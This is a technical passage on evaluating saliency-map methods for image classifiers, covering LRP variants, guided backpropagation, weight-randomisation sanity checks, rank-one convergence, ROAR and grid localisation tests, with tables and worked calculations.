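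SplitLRP applies the z-rule to this doubled network, starting from the positive output. With non-negative weights and activations, the z-rule is the same as the z⁺ rule, so the product of the backward matrices approaches rank one.

On VGG-16, SplitLRP localises objects well. Its brightest point fell on the object in 87.1% of 566 test photographs. The better of two versions of LRP-γ, which gives positive contributions extra weight but keeps the negative ones, scored 68.0%, and guided backpropagation scored 88.7%. On ResNet-18, SplitLRP scored only 58.7%, against 85.2% for LRP-γ. Using the photograph itself as the map scored 57.2%. Since the test checks only whether the brightest point falls on the labelled object, a map can score well without being class-specific.

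Zimmermann and Loho also replaced the weights of VGG-16's last three feed-forward layers with Gaussian noise and compared the maps before and after. Low similarity means the map depends on those layers. HOG correlation compares edge directions, and rank correlation compares the order of pixels by relevance.

| Method | HOG correlation | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45–0.56 |
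| DeconvNet | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| SplitCAM (six versions) | 0.72–0.80 | 0.10–0.73 | 0.15–0.32 |
| SplitGrad (six versions) | 0.68–0.80 | 0.15–0.71 | 0.09–0.31 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

SplitGrad is a stabilised gradient of the split network, and SplitCAM multiplies such gradients by the activations and sums over the channels. Both show much lower similarity than all the baselines, as Zimmermann and Loho write, but only when similarity is measured by SSIM. The ordinary gradient has a far lower HOG correlation than any version of either method, and the gradient times the input has a lower rank correlation.

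SplitLRP's maps keep almost exactly the same pixel order. The lower SSIM doesn't contradict this, because SSIM also depends on overall brightness and contrast, which can change while the pattern stays the same.

Zimmermann and Loho blame exploding gradients caused by the non-negative weights. But SplitLRP normalises relevance in every layer, so, as they note, the total relevance needs no stabilisation. Rank-one convergence is a more direct explanation, although they did not measure it. The two explanations are related because the common part of the signal can explode relative to the signed part even when the total stays fixed.

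One SplitLRP version stops near the top of the convolutional stack, with very few convolutions between it and the randomised layers, yet its rank correlation is still 0.999. The dense layers must therefore remove most of the difference. In a wide dense layer, the average non-negative weight is probably similar for every input, whether the weights are trained or random, so relevance mainly follows the activations.

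SplitGrad allows a more gradual comparison. If one ignores the ReLUs, the gradient of the positive stream is

$$\tfrac12 \big(|W_1|^T \cdots |W_n|^T + W_1^T \cdots W_n^T\big)\, v_k$$

The stabilisation subtracts λ times the first product (Zimmermann and Loho write α for λ). At λ = 0.5, only the signed product remains, which is a multiple of the ordinary gradient. At λ = 0, the whole non-negative product remains.

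For one SplitGrad version near the top of VGG-16's convolutions, the results were:

| λ | Brightest point on the object | Change under small input perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 89.8% | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 94.7% | 0.44 |
| 0.35 | 95.6% | 0.24 |
| 0 | 40.1% | 0.03 |

The purely non-negative gradient localises worse than chance (a random map scored 45.8%) and hardly responds to small changes in the image. Keeping a little of the non-negative product improves on the ordinary gradient, perhaps because it smooths out noise, but it can also weaken the map's dependence on the later layers. For one SplitCAM version in the middle of the network, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the rank correlation in the randomisation test from 0.10 to 0.39.

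## Maps that stay plausible when the weights are randomised

Zimmermann and Loho compared SplitLRP maps before and after filling the late layers with noise. This is a version of a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) because researchers often judged saliency methods by how convincing the maps looked. A map that hardly changes when random numbers replace all the learned weights can't help anyone debug the network or find out what it learned.

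### Random weights and random labels

The cascading version of the weight-randomisation test starts by replacing the output layer's weights with random numbers, recomputing the map and comparing it with the original. Each later step also randomises the next layer down, until the cascade reaches the layer nearest the input. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. At each step, Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised a whole block, including its biases and normalisation variables. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others trained, and ran the cascade in reverse, from the input up.

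In another test, Adebayo and colleagues completely shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised its training set, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, they can't reveal much about how the images relate to the labels.

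The cascade leaves the early layers trained until its last steps, whereas in the label test every layer of the second network has different weights. A method that depends only on the early layers could therefore fail the cascade and still pass the label test.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using SSIM, the correlation between HOG features, and Spearman's rank correlation, which they computed on both the signed maps and their absolute values. They calibrated these measures on unrelated maps by comparing the gradient maps of 50 photographs with Gaussian noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero. The largest value in the calibration was a HOG correlation of 0.078 between two maps of uniform noise.

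These near-zero values are easy to exceed, however, because two maps of the same photograph can share its outlines even if they have nothing else in common, and pure noise has no outlines.

### Edges without learning

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps with the output of an edge detector and found them strikingly similar. They warned that someone who sees a bird's outline in a map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

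They also showed how edges can appear in a map without any learning. Their example is a network with a single 3×3 filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights over the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, the same neurons are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. It changes only where the pattern of active neurons changes, which tends to happen at edges.

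In one dimension, take the arbitrary filter (−1, 0.5, 1) and a row of pixels that drops from 5 to 1. The filter gives a positive result everywhere except at the last 5 and the first 1. For the three pixels on each side of the drop, the gradient is

$$0.5,\;\; 1.5,\;\; 1,\;\; -1,\;\; -0.5,\;\; 0.5$$

and further away it stays at 0.5. The drop stands out although nobody trained the filter to find it.

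This is the ordinary gradient, which passed the test, so visible edges alone do not distinguish a failing method from a passing one. A new random filter changes the gradient's values around the edge, and in a deep network the gradient soon looks like noise, whereas guided backpropagation keeps a clean outline.

### An error in the guided backpropagation code

Sixt and colleagues could not reproduce the published maps for guided backpropagation. They traced the difference to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the randomisation reached the early layers.

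Adebayo and colleagues later corrected these experiments. The corrected paper still counts guided backpropagation as a failure and describes its maps as showing "no change". That description is well supported for the late layers, since Sixt and colleagues also found that randomising the last layer of VGG-16 left the map the same. It is too strong for the early layers, because Nie and colleagues found that randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map.

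One example in the corrected paper seems to support the stronger claim. For an X-ray from a challenge to estimate children's bone age, guided backpropagation gave almost indistinguishable maps for a trained Inception v4 and for one with completely random weights. Input recovery may explain this, because an X-ray has little background for a trained network to filter out.

The insensitivity therefore existed even without the bug, but the bug changed how far it extended. The bug also hid the fact that the map ignores the late layers and depends on the early ones, which is the most useful pattern for explaining the failure.

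### More methods fail

Adebayo and colleagues reported failures only for guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM. Sixt and colleagues tested the other modified backpropagation methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, randomising the weights layer by layer and comparing the maps by SSIM. For the z⁺ rule, PatternAttribution and the other converging methods, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. The maps of the remaining methods, including DeepLIFT, changed clearly.

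These comparisons needed a correction for sign, because a random last layer can reverse the colours of a converged map. SSIM between the original and the reversed map would be low, so a method that ignores the last layer almost completely would seem to depend on it. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original with both the new map and its inverted copy, and reported the higher SSIM.

Taking the higher value can only raise the similarity, so it makes a method slightly more likely to be judged insensitive. This can't explain the gap between the groups, because a map whose pattern has changed does not match the original in either version.

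Taking absolute values, as Adebayo and colleagues did for one of their measures, also removes the signs, but it can make maps look alike for reasons unrelated to convergence. It discards the sign of each pixel separately, while a converged chain can only flip the sign of the whole map.

### What rank-one convergence predicts

When the product of the first few layers' backward matrices is $c\,\gamma^T$, the weights above them can change only the map's scale or sign. The similarity should therefore stay near 1 during the cascade, at least until the randomisation reaches the layers that determine $c$. In the reverse cascade, it can fall at the first step.

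The layers nearest the pixels have the most influence on $c$, and each layer further up has less. For example, a chain of six layers that each use the two-neuron matrix $B$, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), gives the map (0.571, 0.429), to within 0.001. If we replace the top three layers with any other conserving non-negative matrices, the first entry stays between 0.556 and 0.583, because the bottom three layers prevent a larger change. Replacing only the bottom layer with a matrix with columns (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) moves the map to (0.5, 0.5).

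This agrees with the cascade results of Sixt and colleagues for the z⁺ rule. It also explains why PatternAttribution can fail the same test even without a chain of non-negative matrices, since any backward product that approaches rank one has this property.

Once the early layers are randomised too, the map is a multiple of a new vector $c'$. The theory doesn't predict whether $c'$ will be very different from $c$ or almost the same, and rank one doesn't imply that either vector resembles the photograph.

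Yet some similarity survives full randomisation in the map comparisons that *Playing the Network Backward* reports. On the image transformer ViT-B/16, LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 kept an absolute rank correlation of 0.454 and a HOG correlation of 0.469 with the original map. On VGG-16, the values for LRP-ε were 0.341 and 0.457. LRP-ε is the z-rule with a small constant that stabilises the denominators, and the z-rule showed no convergence in the CSC test. Something other than convergence must therefore preserve part of the map.

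### Large activations stay large

One possible explanation lies in the forward pass. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcomings of top-down randomization-based sanity checks* that randomising the weights from the top layer down preserves the scale of the activations with high probability, so neurons with large activations keep making large contributions.

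A saliency map can stay similar after the weights are randomised and still be faithful, which is a serious objection to how people read the randomisation test. If one neuron below the random layer has an activation of 10 and the others have activations near 1, that neuron will probably contribute the most to the new output, whatever random weights the next layer receives. A faithful explanation of the randomised network would then highlight the same place as before.

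A rough calculation, not taken from these papers, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let the activations $h_i$ follow an exponential distribution, and compare the contributions $h_i w_i$ and $h_i v_i$ under two unrelated sets of Gaussian weights. With signs, the correlation between them is 0. After taking absolute values, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\operatorname{var}(h)}{\mathbb{E}[h^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[h]^2} \approx 0.47$$

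So a correlation of about 0.5 between unsigned maps can come from the shared activations alone, even for a method that uses every weight correctly.

Under the z⁺ rule, if 512 neurons with random weights all pass down positive relevance, each neuron below receives its activation times a sum of 512 non-negative terms. These sums vary by only about 6% between neurons, so the relevance is almost proportional to the activations, and the results for two unrelated sets of weights have a correlation of 0.99. Under a signed rule, the sum over 512 neurons still has a random size and sign, and the correlation between absolute values stays at 0.47.

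The objection therefore accounts well for moderate similarity in methods that keep signs. For the z⁺ rule, it describes the same process as rank-one convergence, with $c$ close to the pattern of activations. Highlighting the activations is reasonable, but it does not show a user why the network chose one class over another. The class-swap test separates the same two groups of methods without changing any weights.

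Zheng and colleagues also mention that Binder, Weber and colleagues found inconsistencies between how randomisation and occlusion tests rank saliency methods. Occlusion tests remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure the effect on the output. A map that marks the strongly activated object can do well on these tests even if it would be the same for every other class, because removing the object lowers its class score. The two tests measure different properties, so a disagreement in their rankings doesn't show which is wrong.

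### When the task makes the maps agree

Most benchmark photographs contain one object in front of a background. Edges, strong activations and class evidence all tend to lie on that object, so even a random network may produce a map that highlights it. In that case, the trained and random networks produce similar maps because of the dataset.

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), tested this explanation by building images with more than one object. In one task, each image contains a digit and a shape. They trained one network to predict the digit and another to predict the shape, and compared both with a random network of the same architecture. The correct map for the shape network is partly known, because it should mark the shape and leave out the digit.

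On these tasks, the maps marked the object that determined the label and clearly differed from those of the random network. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the results of the original test depend on the data distribution and that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

Their first conclusion is convincing, because only the task changed. Whether the second is convincing depends on what one wants to test. The digit network, the shape network and the random network differ in all their layers, as in the test with random labels. A network that never needs the digit can learn to suppress it in the early or middle layers, which guided backpropagation depends on. A z⁺ map could pass too, because the differences between the networks would also change $c$.

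A method can therefore pass this test while ignoring the last layers completely. One could detect that failure with the same images by training a single network on both tasks, with shared lower layers and separate outputs for digit and shape, and comparing the maps for the two outputs. The shared layers would have to keep information about both objects, so a map could mark the right one only by using the layers above them.

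### Multiplying by the input

Maps can also be similar because of how software prepares them. Zheng and colleagues list preprocessing among the suggested changes to the test, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues addressed preprocessing in 2021.

Several methods end by multiplying the relevance by the input, and many programs then take absolute values. To examine the multiplication, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by two unrelated random vectors in place of gradients. If a fifth of the image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, roughly as in a handwritten digit, both products are zero on the same four fifths of the image.

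If we take absolute values, every remaining pixel ranks above all the zeros in both maps, so the rank correlation between the maps is 0.98 even though the order within the digit is completely random. If we keep the signs, the random positive and negative values fall on either side of the zeros, and the rank correlation is 0.

An absolute rank correlation of 0.98 in a randomisation test on such images would therefore not be evidence about the backward rule. The problem is smaller for natural photographs, which have few pixels that are exactly zero, but the multiplication still copies some of the photograph's structure into the map.

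For linear models, multiplying by the input is still correct if the map is meant to show contributions. A zero-valued pixel contributes nothing to the score $w \cdot x$, whatever its weight, so the maps for the trained and random networks should agree on the black background. To allow for this, one can compare the maps before the multiplication or only on nonzero pixels.

### Noise can help a method pass

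Noise can also make a method look more sensitive to the weights than it is. Suppose the maps from before and after randomisation share an identical component, but each also has its own noise with four times the variance of that component. Their correlation is 0.2, so the method appears to depend strongly on the randomised weights. If each map is averaged over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, and the noise is independent between copies, the correlation rises to 0.93, which shows that most of the apparent sensitivity came from noise.

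This matters for gradient methods, whose maps are noisy in deep networks. Zheng and colleagues mention sampling as one proposed way to reduce the effect of noise on the test, and Hedström and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a method still passes after averaging, its sensitivity is more likely to reflect the weights. The converging methods, by contrast, already produce smooth maps, so noise cannot cause or hide their failure.

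### A cosine near 1 with a rank correlation near 0

The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure, even when the saliency method and preprocessing are fixed. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, studied small image transformers for medical pictures, which divide each image into 196 patches and score every patch. He compared the maps before and after randomising all the weights, using four images from each of seven datasets. The third measure in the table is the fraction of the top-scoring tenth of patches that the two maps share, which would be about 0.10 if the rankings were unrelated.

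| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own patch scores | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM for patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images.

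By cosine similarity, gradient attention rollout and RISE seem to ignore the weights completely. By the other two measures, they depend on them about as much as possible. Angelakis attributes the high cosines to smooth, non-negative maps, and the arithmetic supports him. Let each map consist of a constant plus variations that are unrelated between the two maps, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the variations divided by the constant. The cosine is then

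$$\frac{1}{1+s^2}$$

Variations of only about 20% of the mean are enough to lower the cosine to 0.963, and variations below about 2% give a cosine that rounds to 1.000. The constant part dominates the cosine but doesn't show which patches matter. Rescaling for display usually stretches the variations over the whole colour range, so the two maps may look very different to a user despite their high cosine.

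Subtracting the mean before computing the cosine gives Pearson's correlation, which removes this problem but still gives large values more weight than small ones. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used both Pearson's and the rank correlation in the cascading test on an image transformer, and Pearson's was higher. The rank correlation, however, gives the order of hundreds of almost irrelevant patches as much weight as the order of the important ones. SSIM can understate similarity, as it did for SplitLRP, whose maps kept their pixel order while their SSIM fell to about 0.5.

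Angelakis did not test LRP because he had no relevance-conserving rule for his architecture, so the table has no scores for the z⁺ family. The table does show that one high similarity score is weak evidence of insensitivity when the maps are smooth and non-negative. The evidence is stronger for the converging methods on VGG-16, because SSIM compares local patterns and the summed difference between the cat and dog maps was tiny even after rescaling.

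### Different paths to the same pixels

While all these measures compare finished maps, *Playing the Network Backward* compares the backward calculations. It describes both the gradient and LRP-αβ as games in which two players move from the output towards the input, one neuron at a time, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. The moves define a probability for every backward path $\zeta$. A pixel's relevance is the sum of the weights of all the paths that end there, with a sign that depends on whose turn it is.

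For two networks $A$ and $B$ with path probabilities $\Pi_A$ and $\Pi_B$, the paper uses the Hellinger distance

$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_\zeta \sqrt{\Pi_A(\zeta)\, \Pi_B(\zeta)}}$$

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks share no paths. A single backward pass computes $H$ exactly despite the enormous number of paths, because each step depends only on the current position.

In the cascading test, $H$ rose as soon as the first layer was randomised, then levelled off near its value for a fully random network, for both the gradient's game and LRP's. The level was somewhat below 1 because some short paths stop at inactive neurons in both networks. Counting only the paths that reach the input brought the value for fully random networks to about 1. The maps still kept the partial similarity described above. Across images, the rank correlation between $H$ and the similarity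 of the maps was at most 0.19 in absolute value, so similar maps were very weak evidence of similar calculations.

A random walk with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose both neurons pass their relevance to the pixels in the same proportions. The trained last layer sends 90% of the relevance to the first neuron and 10% to the second, and a random last layer reverses these shares. The sum in the formula is $2\sqrt{0.9 \cdot 0.1} = 0.6$, so $H$ is 0.63, but the two maps are identical. The rule loses the information about the last layer when it adds up the paths at each pixel. In a rank-one chain, this happens for every possible last layer.

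The distance $H$ is sensitive almost by construction. If only the last layer changes, $H$ depends only on the shares in that layer, whether or not the layers below erase the difference. $H$ also saturates quickly with depth: if the sum is 0.8 for each layer on its own, it falls to 0.03 over sixteen layers, which gives an $H$ of 0.99. A large $H$ therefore can't show that a network has changed in an important way.

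The paper offers some evidence that the distance is still informative. It increased steadily with the amount of noise added to the input, and for every architecture at least one of the two games distinguished same-class image pairs from different-class pairs. But a user who sees only the heat map has no access to the paths, and the paper acknowledges that the maps themselves still fail.

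## Which evidence tells the explanations apart

When a saliency map hardly changes after someone explains a different class or randomises the later weights, there are at least four possible reasons:

- Rank-one convergence: the backward matrices of the lower layers multiply out to nearly $c\,\gamma^T$, so everything above them can only rescale the map.
- Input recovery: the backward rule adds up the weight vectors of active neurons, which point partly towards the input whatever the class.
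- Preserved activation scale: neurons with large activations keep making large contributions after the weights above them change.
- An insensitive similarity measure: the map does change, but the score used for the comparison barely registers it.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Under the z⁺ rule, a converged map is often close to the pattern of activations, so the first three overlap. Separating them requires an intervention for which they predict different results.

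### Six interventions

In the table, "exchanging masks" means running the network on two photographs and using one photograph's forward masks in the other's backward pass.

| Intervention | Rank-one convergence | Input recovery | Preserved activation scale | Insensitive measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the starting vector, keep the input | Same map, perhaps with reversed sign | Similar map | Same strong regions, signs may differ | High score, other measures disagree |
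| Randomise only early layers | Map can change completely | Map still resembles the input | Map changes with the activations | High score, other measures disagree |
| Randomise only late layers | Same map | Similar map | Partly similar map | High score, other measures disagree |
| Thin out late weights | Same map if the layers below have converged | Less of the input if few neurons remain | Similar map while strong neurons stay connected | High score, other measures disagree |
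| Exchange forward masks | No change from late masks, possible change from early ones | Map resembles the photograph that supplied the masks | Neurons that are strong and active in both photographs dominate | High score, other measures disagree |
| Compare the map with the input | No prediction | Close match | Match where activations are large | High score with unrelated photographs too |

Randomising the late layers is the most common test, but it is the least informative one here because every explanation predicts at least some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. Randomising the early layers distinguishes the explanations better. When Nie and colleagues gave VGG-16 random weights throughout, guided backpropagation still reproduced the photograph, a result predicted by input recovery but not by rank-one convergence.

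Exchanging masks between inputs could be even more informative. The earlier example has eight neurons with weights (±2, ±1) and (±1, ±2). If every neuron receives a relevance of 1, guided backpropagation gives the map (6, 0) for the input (3, 1) and (0, 6) for the input (1, 3). If the backward pass for (3, 1) uses the masks of (1, 3), the map becomes (0, 6). This map has a cosine of 0.32 with the network's actual input, (3, 1), and 0.95 with (1, 3), the input that supplied the masks. With near-parallel patterns like those in the PatternNet example, the masks could turn the map by at most 13 degrees.

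### Gaussian, ring and uniform weights

Zheng and colleagues ran three experiments on VGG-16 to compare their account of input recovery with other theories. In one, they gave the network random weights drawn from a Gaussian, uniformly from a ring, or uniformly between −1 and 1 for each entry. Only the first two distributions are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. The researchers then measured the cosine between map and photograph for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺ rule. Ring weights did about as well as Gaussian ones, but per-entry uniform weights did clearly worse and also distorted the colours.

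Zheng and colleagues count this against Nie and colleagues, whose theorem assumes Gaussian weights. But Gaussian weights are only a sufficient condition in the theorem, so it implies nothing about ring weights. The comparison is also a weak test because the two distributions are nearly the same in high dimensions. The length of a Gaussian weight vector with 4,608 entries varies by only about 1%, so such vectors lie close to a sphere, the high-dimensional counterpart of a ring.

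The poor result for uniform weights may be mostly due to something other than their lack of isotropy, which should reduce alignment only slightly. For a layer with two inputs and the input vector (3, 1), a short calculation shows that the average weight vector of the active neurons points along (4.3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the input vector. With more inputs, the weighted sums become nearly Gaussian and the difference in direction shrinks further, unless a few inputs dominate.

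This experiment compares two versions of input recovery. Its result isn't evidence for or against rank-one convergence, which doesn't predict how closely a map resembles the input.

### Removing weights instead of randomising them

The second experiment tests the rank-one convergence theory. Zheng and colleagues argue that this theory predicts the same map after any change to the top layers, whereas their own predicts a different map if the change disrupts the build-up of alignment. They therefore set most weights to zero instead of randomising them. In the dense layers they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons, and in the convolutional layers only the first row and column of each kernel. The maps lost much more of their content than after randomisation, though they show this only in pictures, without a similarity score.

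Removal on this scale leaves many pairs of columns without overlap, a case that the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes. Keeping 0.25% of the inputs leaves about 63 of 25,088 in VGG-16's first dense layer and about 10 of 4,096 in each of the other two. Suppose all neurons in a layer keep the same ten inputs, five of them are active, and each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. The probability that no input contributes positively to both of two given neurons is then $(3/4)^5$, or about 24%. If each neuron kept its own random ten inputs, almost no pair of neurons would share an input.

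Even where columns overlap, convergence is slower in layers with fewer contributions. By the width estimate from the section on negative relevance, a z⁺ layer with 4,096 contributions reduces the difference between two relevance vectors to about 2% of its original size, but a layer with ten reduces it only to 46%.

Another reason to expect gaps in the maps is that relevance may enter the convolutions at only some positions. The first dense layer takes 512 channels from each of 7×7 positions. If the 63 remaining inputs are a random selection, they cover about 36 of the 49 positions, and if only a fifth of those inputs are active, relevance enters at about 12 positions. Convolutions spread relevance sideways slowly, so the other regions would stay faint. This is compatible with the local convergence that Sixt and colleagues describe for convolutional layers.

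Thinning each 3×3 kernel to its first row and column also distorts the map, because those positions leave out the centre. If the remaining weights are of similar size, relevance drifts on average 0.4 positions up and 0.4 to the left per layer. Random weights don't cause this drift.

Zheng and colleagues say they thinned the top layers, but not how many convolutional layers that included, and this affects what their result shows. If the change reached the layers near the pixels, $c$ would change, and rank-one convergence would predict a new map. If the layers below the change had already converged across the whole image, the lost content would contradict the theory. A CSC measurement on the untouched layers would show which case applies.

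The experiment shows that class-insensitive methods respond to at least some changes in the later weights. This limits the rank-one account but doesn't refute it, because global convergence in VGG-16 depends on the dense layers that were thinned.

### Large and small activations

In their third experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on large activations, as the account of Binder, Weber and colleagues suggests. For each layer of the trained VGG-16, they started one backward pass at the largest 10% of the activations and another at the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones, then measured how well each map aligned with the input. The two maps clearly differed in alignment when the passes started in the lower layers, but this difference disappeared when they started in higher layers. Zheng and colleagues conclude that large activations are not the deciding factor.

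The experiment shows that the choice of neurons in a high layer has little effect on the map's alignment with the input. Rank-one convergence would produce the same result, because the experiment changes the starting vector but not the input.

The experiment is an incomplete test of preserved activation scale because it excludes large activations only in the starting layer. The z⁺ rule multiplies by the activations in every layer below, so large ones there can still receive most of the relevance. The result is stronger for guided backpropagation, which uses only whether a neuron is active. But Binder, Weber and colleagues ask what happens when weights are randomised, and this experiment didn't randomise any.

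Two maps can align equally well with the input and still differ. The maps (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the input (1, 0, 0), but only 0.5 with each other. A more direct test of whether the size of the activations keeps the map the same would be to replace every positive activation in the z⁺ formula with 1 and then randomise the late layers. If the map still didn't change, the size of the activations couldn't be the reason.

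### Deletion tests and single objects

Guided backpropagation does well on both deletion tests (the occlusion tests mentioned earlier) and localisation tests, as these ResNet-18 results from Zimmermann and Loho show. The first column gives the area under the curve for the drop in class score as the test removes the 20% of pixels with the highest saliency, so higher is better.

| Method | Drop in class score | Share of the map on the object | Brightest point on the object |
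|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1.757 | 0.621 | 86.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.226 | 0.528 | 77.7% |
| DeconvNet | 1.203 | 0.484 | 66.6% |
| Random map | 1.067 | 0.425 | 44.0% |

Guided backpropagation beats integrated gradients in every column, although of the two methods, only guided backpropagation converged in the CSC tests on other networks. On photographs with one labelled object, a map that marks the object's edges does well on both tests, whether the edges come from rank-one convergence, input recovery or large activations.

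Deletion also produces images unlike any the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

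### Retraining after deletion

To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed fraction of the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

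In ROAR, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Sixt and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly, although only guided backpropagation converges, so ROAR doesn't separate methods that converge from those that don't.

Smaller studies on CIFAR-10 support this. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't fall for either method until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for integrated gradients, and similar scores for RectGrad and guided backpropagation.

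A ROAR score can improve when a map loses all its information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example where the input is two random bits and the label equals the first bit. One method marks either bit, depending on the model, while another always marks the first bit. Deleting the first bit removes everything that could predict the label, so the method that always marks it gets the better ROAR score, although its map is the same for every model.

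They also found that blurry maps have an advantage in ROAR. On the bird dataset CUB-200, networks retrained on images missing half their pixels at random positions reached 71% accuracy, but only 28% when the images were missing a random rectangle of the same total area. Blurring the maps with a Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. The maps of converging methods tend to be smoother than the gradient's, so a better ROAR score for them might reflect only their smoothness.

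ROAR also uses only one class's map per image, usually the predicted class's, so it never compares maps of two classes for the same image. It can even penalise a map for depending on the class. If a method always marked row 1 for cats and row 2 for dogs, the position of the deleted row would reveal the label to the retrained network. Accuracy would then stay high, which ROAR counts against the method. A class-insensitive map can't reveal the label this way.

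### Grids of several objects

A grid of photographs from different classes makes class-insensitivity visible. In the Grid Pointing Game, which Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, the network receives a 2×2 grid of photographs that it classifies with at least 99% confidence on their own. For each of the four classes, the score is the share of positive relevance inside the correct cell:

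$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive relevance in cell } i}{\text{positive relevance in all cells}}$$

If a method gives all four classes the same map, each class's score is its share of that map's relevance. The four scores add up to 1, so their average is exactly 0.25, whatever the map highlights. For instance, a map with 70% of its relevance on the cat and 10% on each of the other three animals scores 0.7 for the cat and 0.1 for each of the others. The same map could look excellent on single photographs.

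But a score near 0.25 can also come from noise. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested larger networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Every backward method they tested except LRP localised poorly at the input pixels, including not only guided backpropagation but also the gradient and integrated gradients, which depend on the class.

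Smoothing helps to distinguish maps that lack class information from maps in which noise obscures it. Rao and colleagues blurred the integrated gradients maps for VGG-19 with a wide Gaussian filter, and the blurred maps localised better than Grad-CAM. Blurring can't raise the average score of a class-insensitive method, because its four maps are identical before and after blurring. The integrated gradients maps must therefore have contained class information. Rao and colleagues smoothed only these maps and those from gradient times input, so the same check on guided backpropagation is still missing.

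However, a failure to improve wouldn't be conclusive. Smoothing the gradient times the input didn't help in networks with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest this is because batch normalisation centres the next layer's inputs on zero, which makes the signs of the contributions close to random.

A composite form of LRP, with a signed rule in the dense layers and the z⁺ rule in most of the convolutions, localised well at every depth. Rao and colleagues also varied a parameter γ that gives extra weight to positive contributions in the convolutions. Localisation at the pixels was poor when γ was 0.01 or below and good at higher values, including the limit in which only positive contributions count. They explain that a positive-only rule preserves the signs relevance has when it leaves the final layers.

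This fits the earlier description of a locally converged map as $s_p(k)\,c_p$. A grid-cell score, like a bounding-box score, measures only the strengths $s_p(k)$, not whether the pattern inside the cell depends on the class.

The good result on ResNet-152 is more surprising, because Sixt and colleagues found that the composite still converges globally on ResNet-50. One difference is that the grids are 448 pixels wide, so the last convolutions work on 14×14 positions instead of 7×7, and relevance takes more layers to spread across them.

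### Cells that cannot affect the output

In an ordinary grid of photographs, a second dog might raise the score of the first dog's breed, so relevance outside the correct cell isn't always a mistake. Rao and colleagues built DiFull, in which each photograph passes through the convolutions separately and has its own classifier. Pixels in the other cells can't affect the score, so any relevance there is a mistake. Two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class, to catch methods that mark every object of that class.

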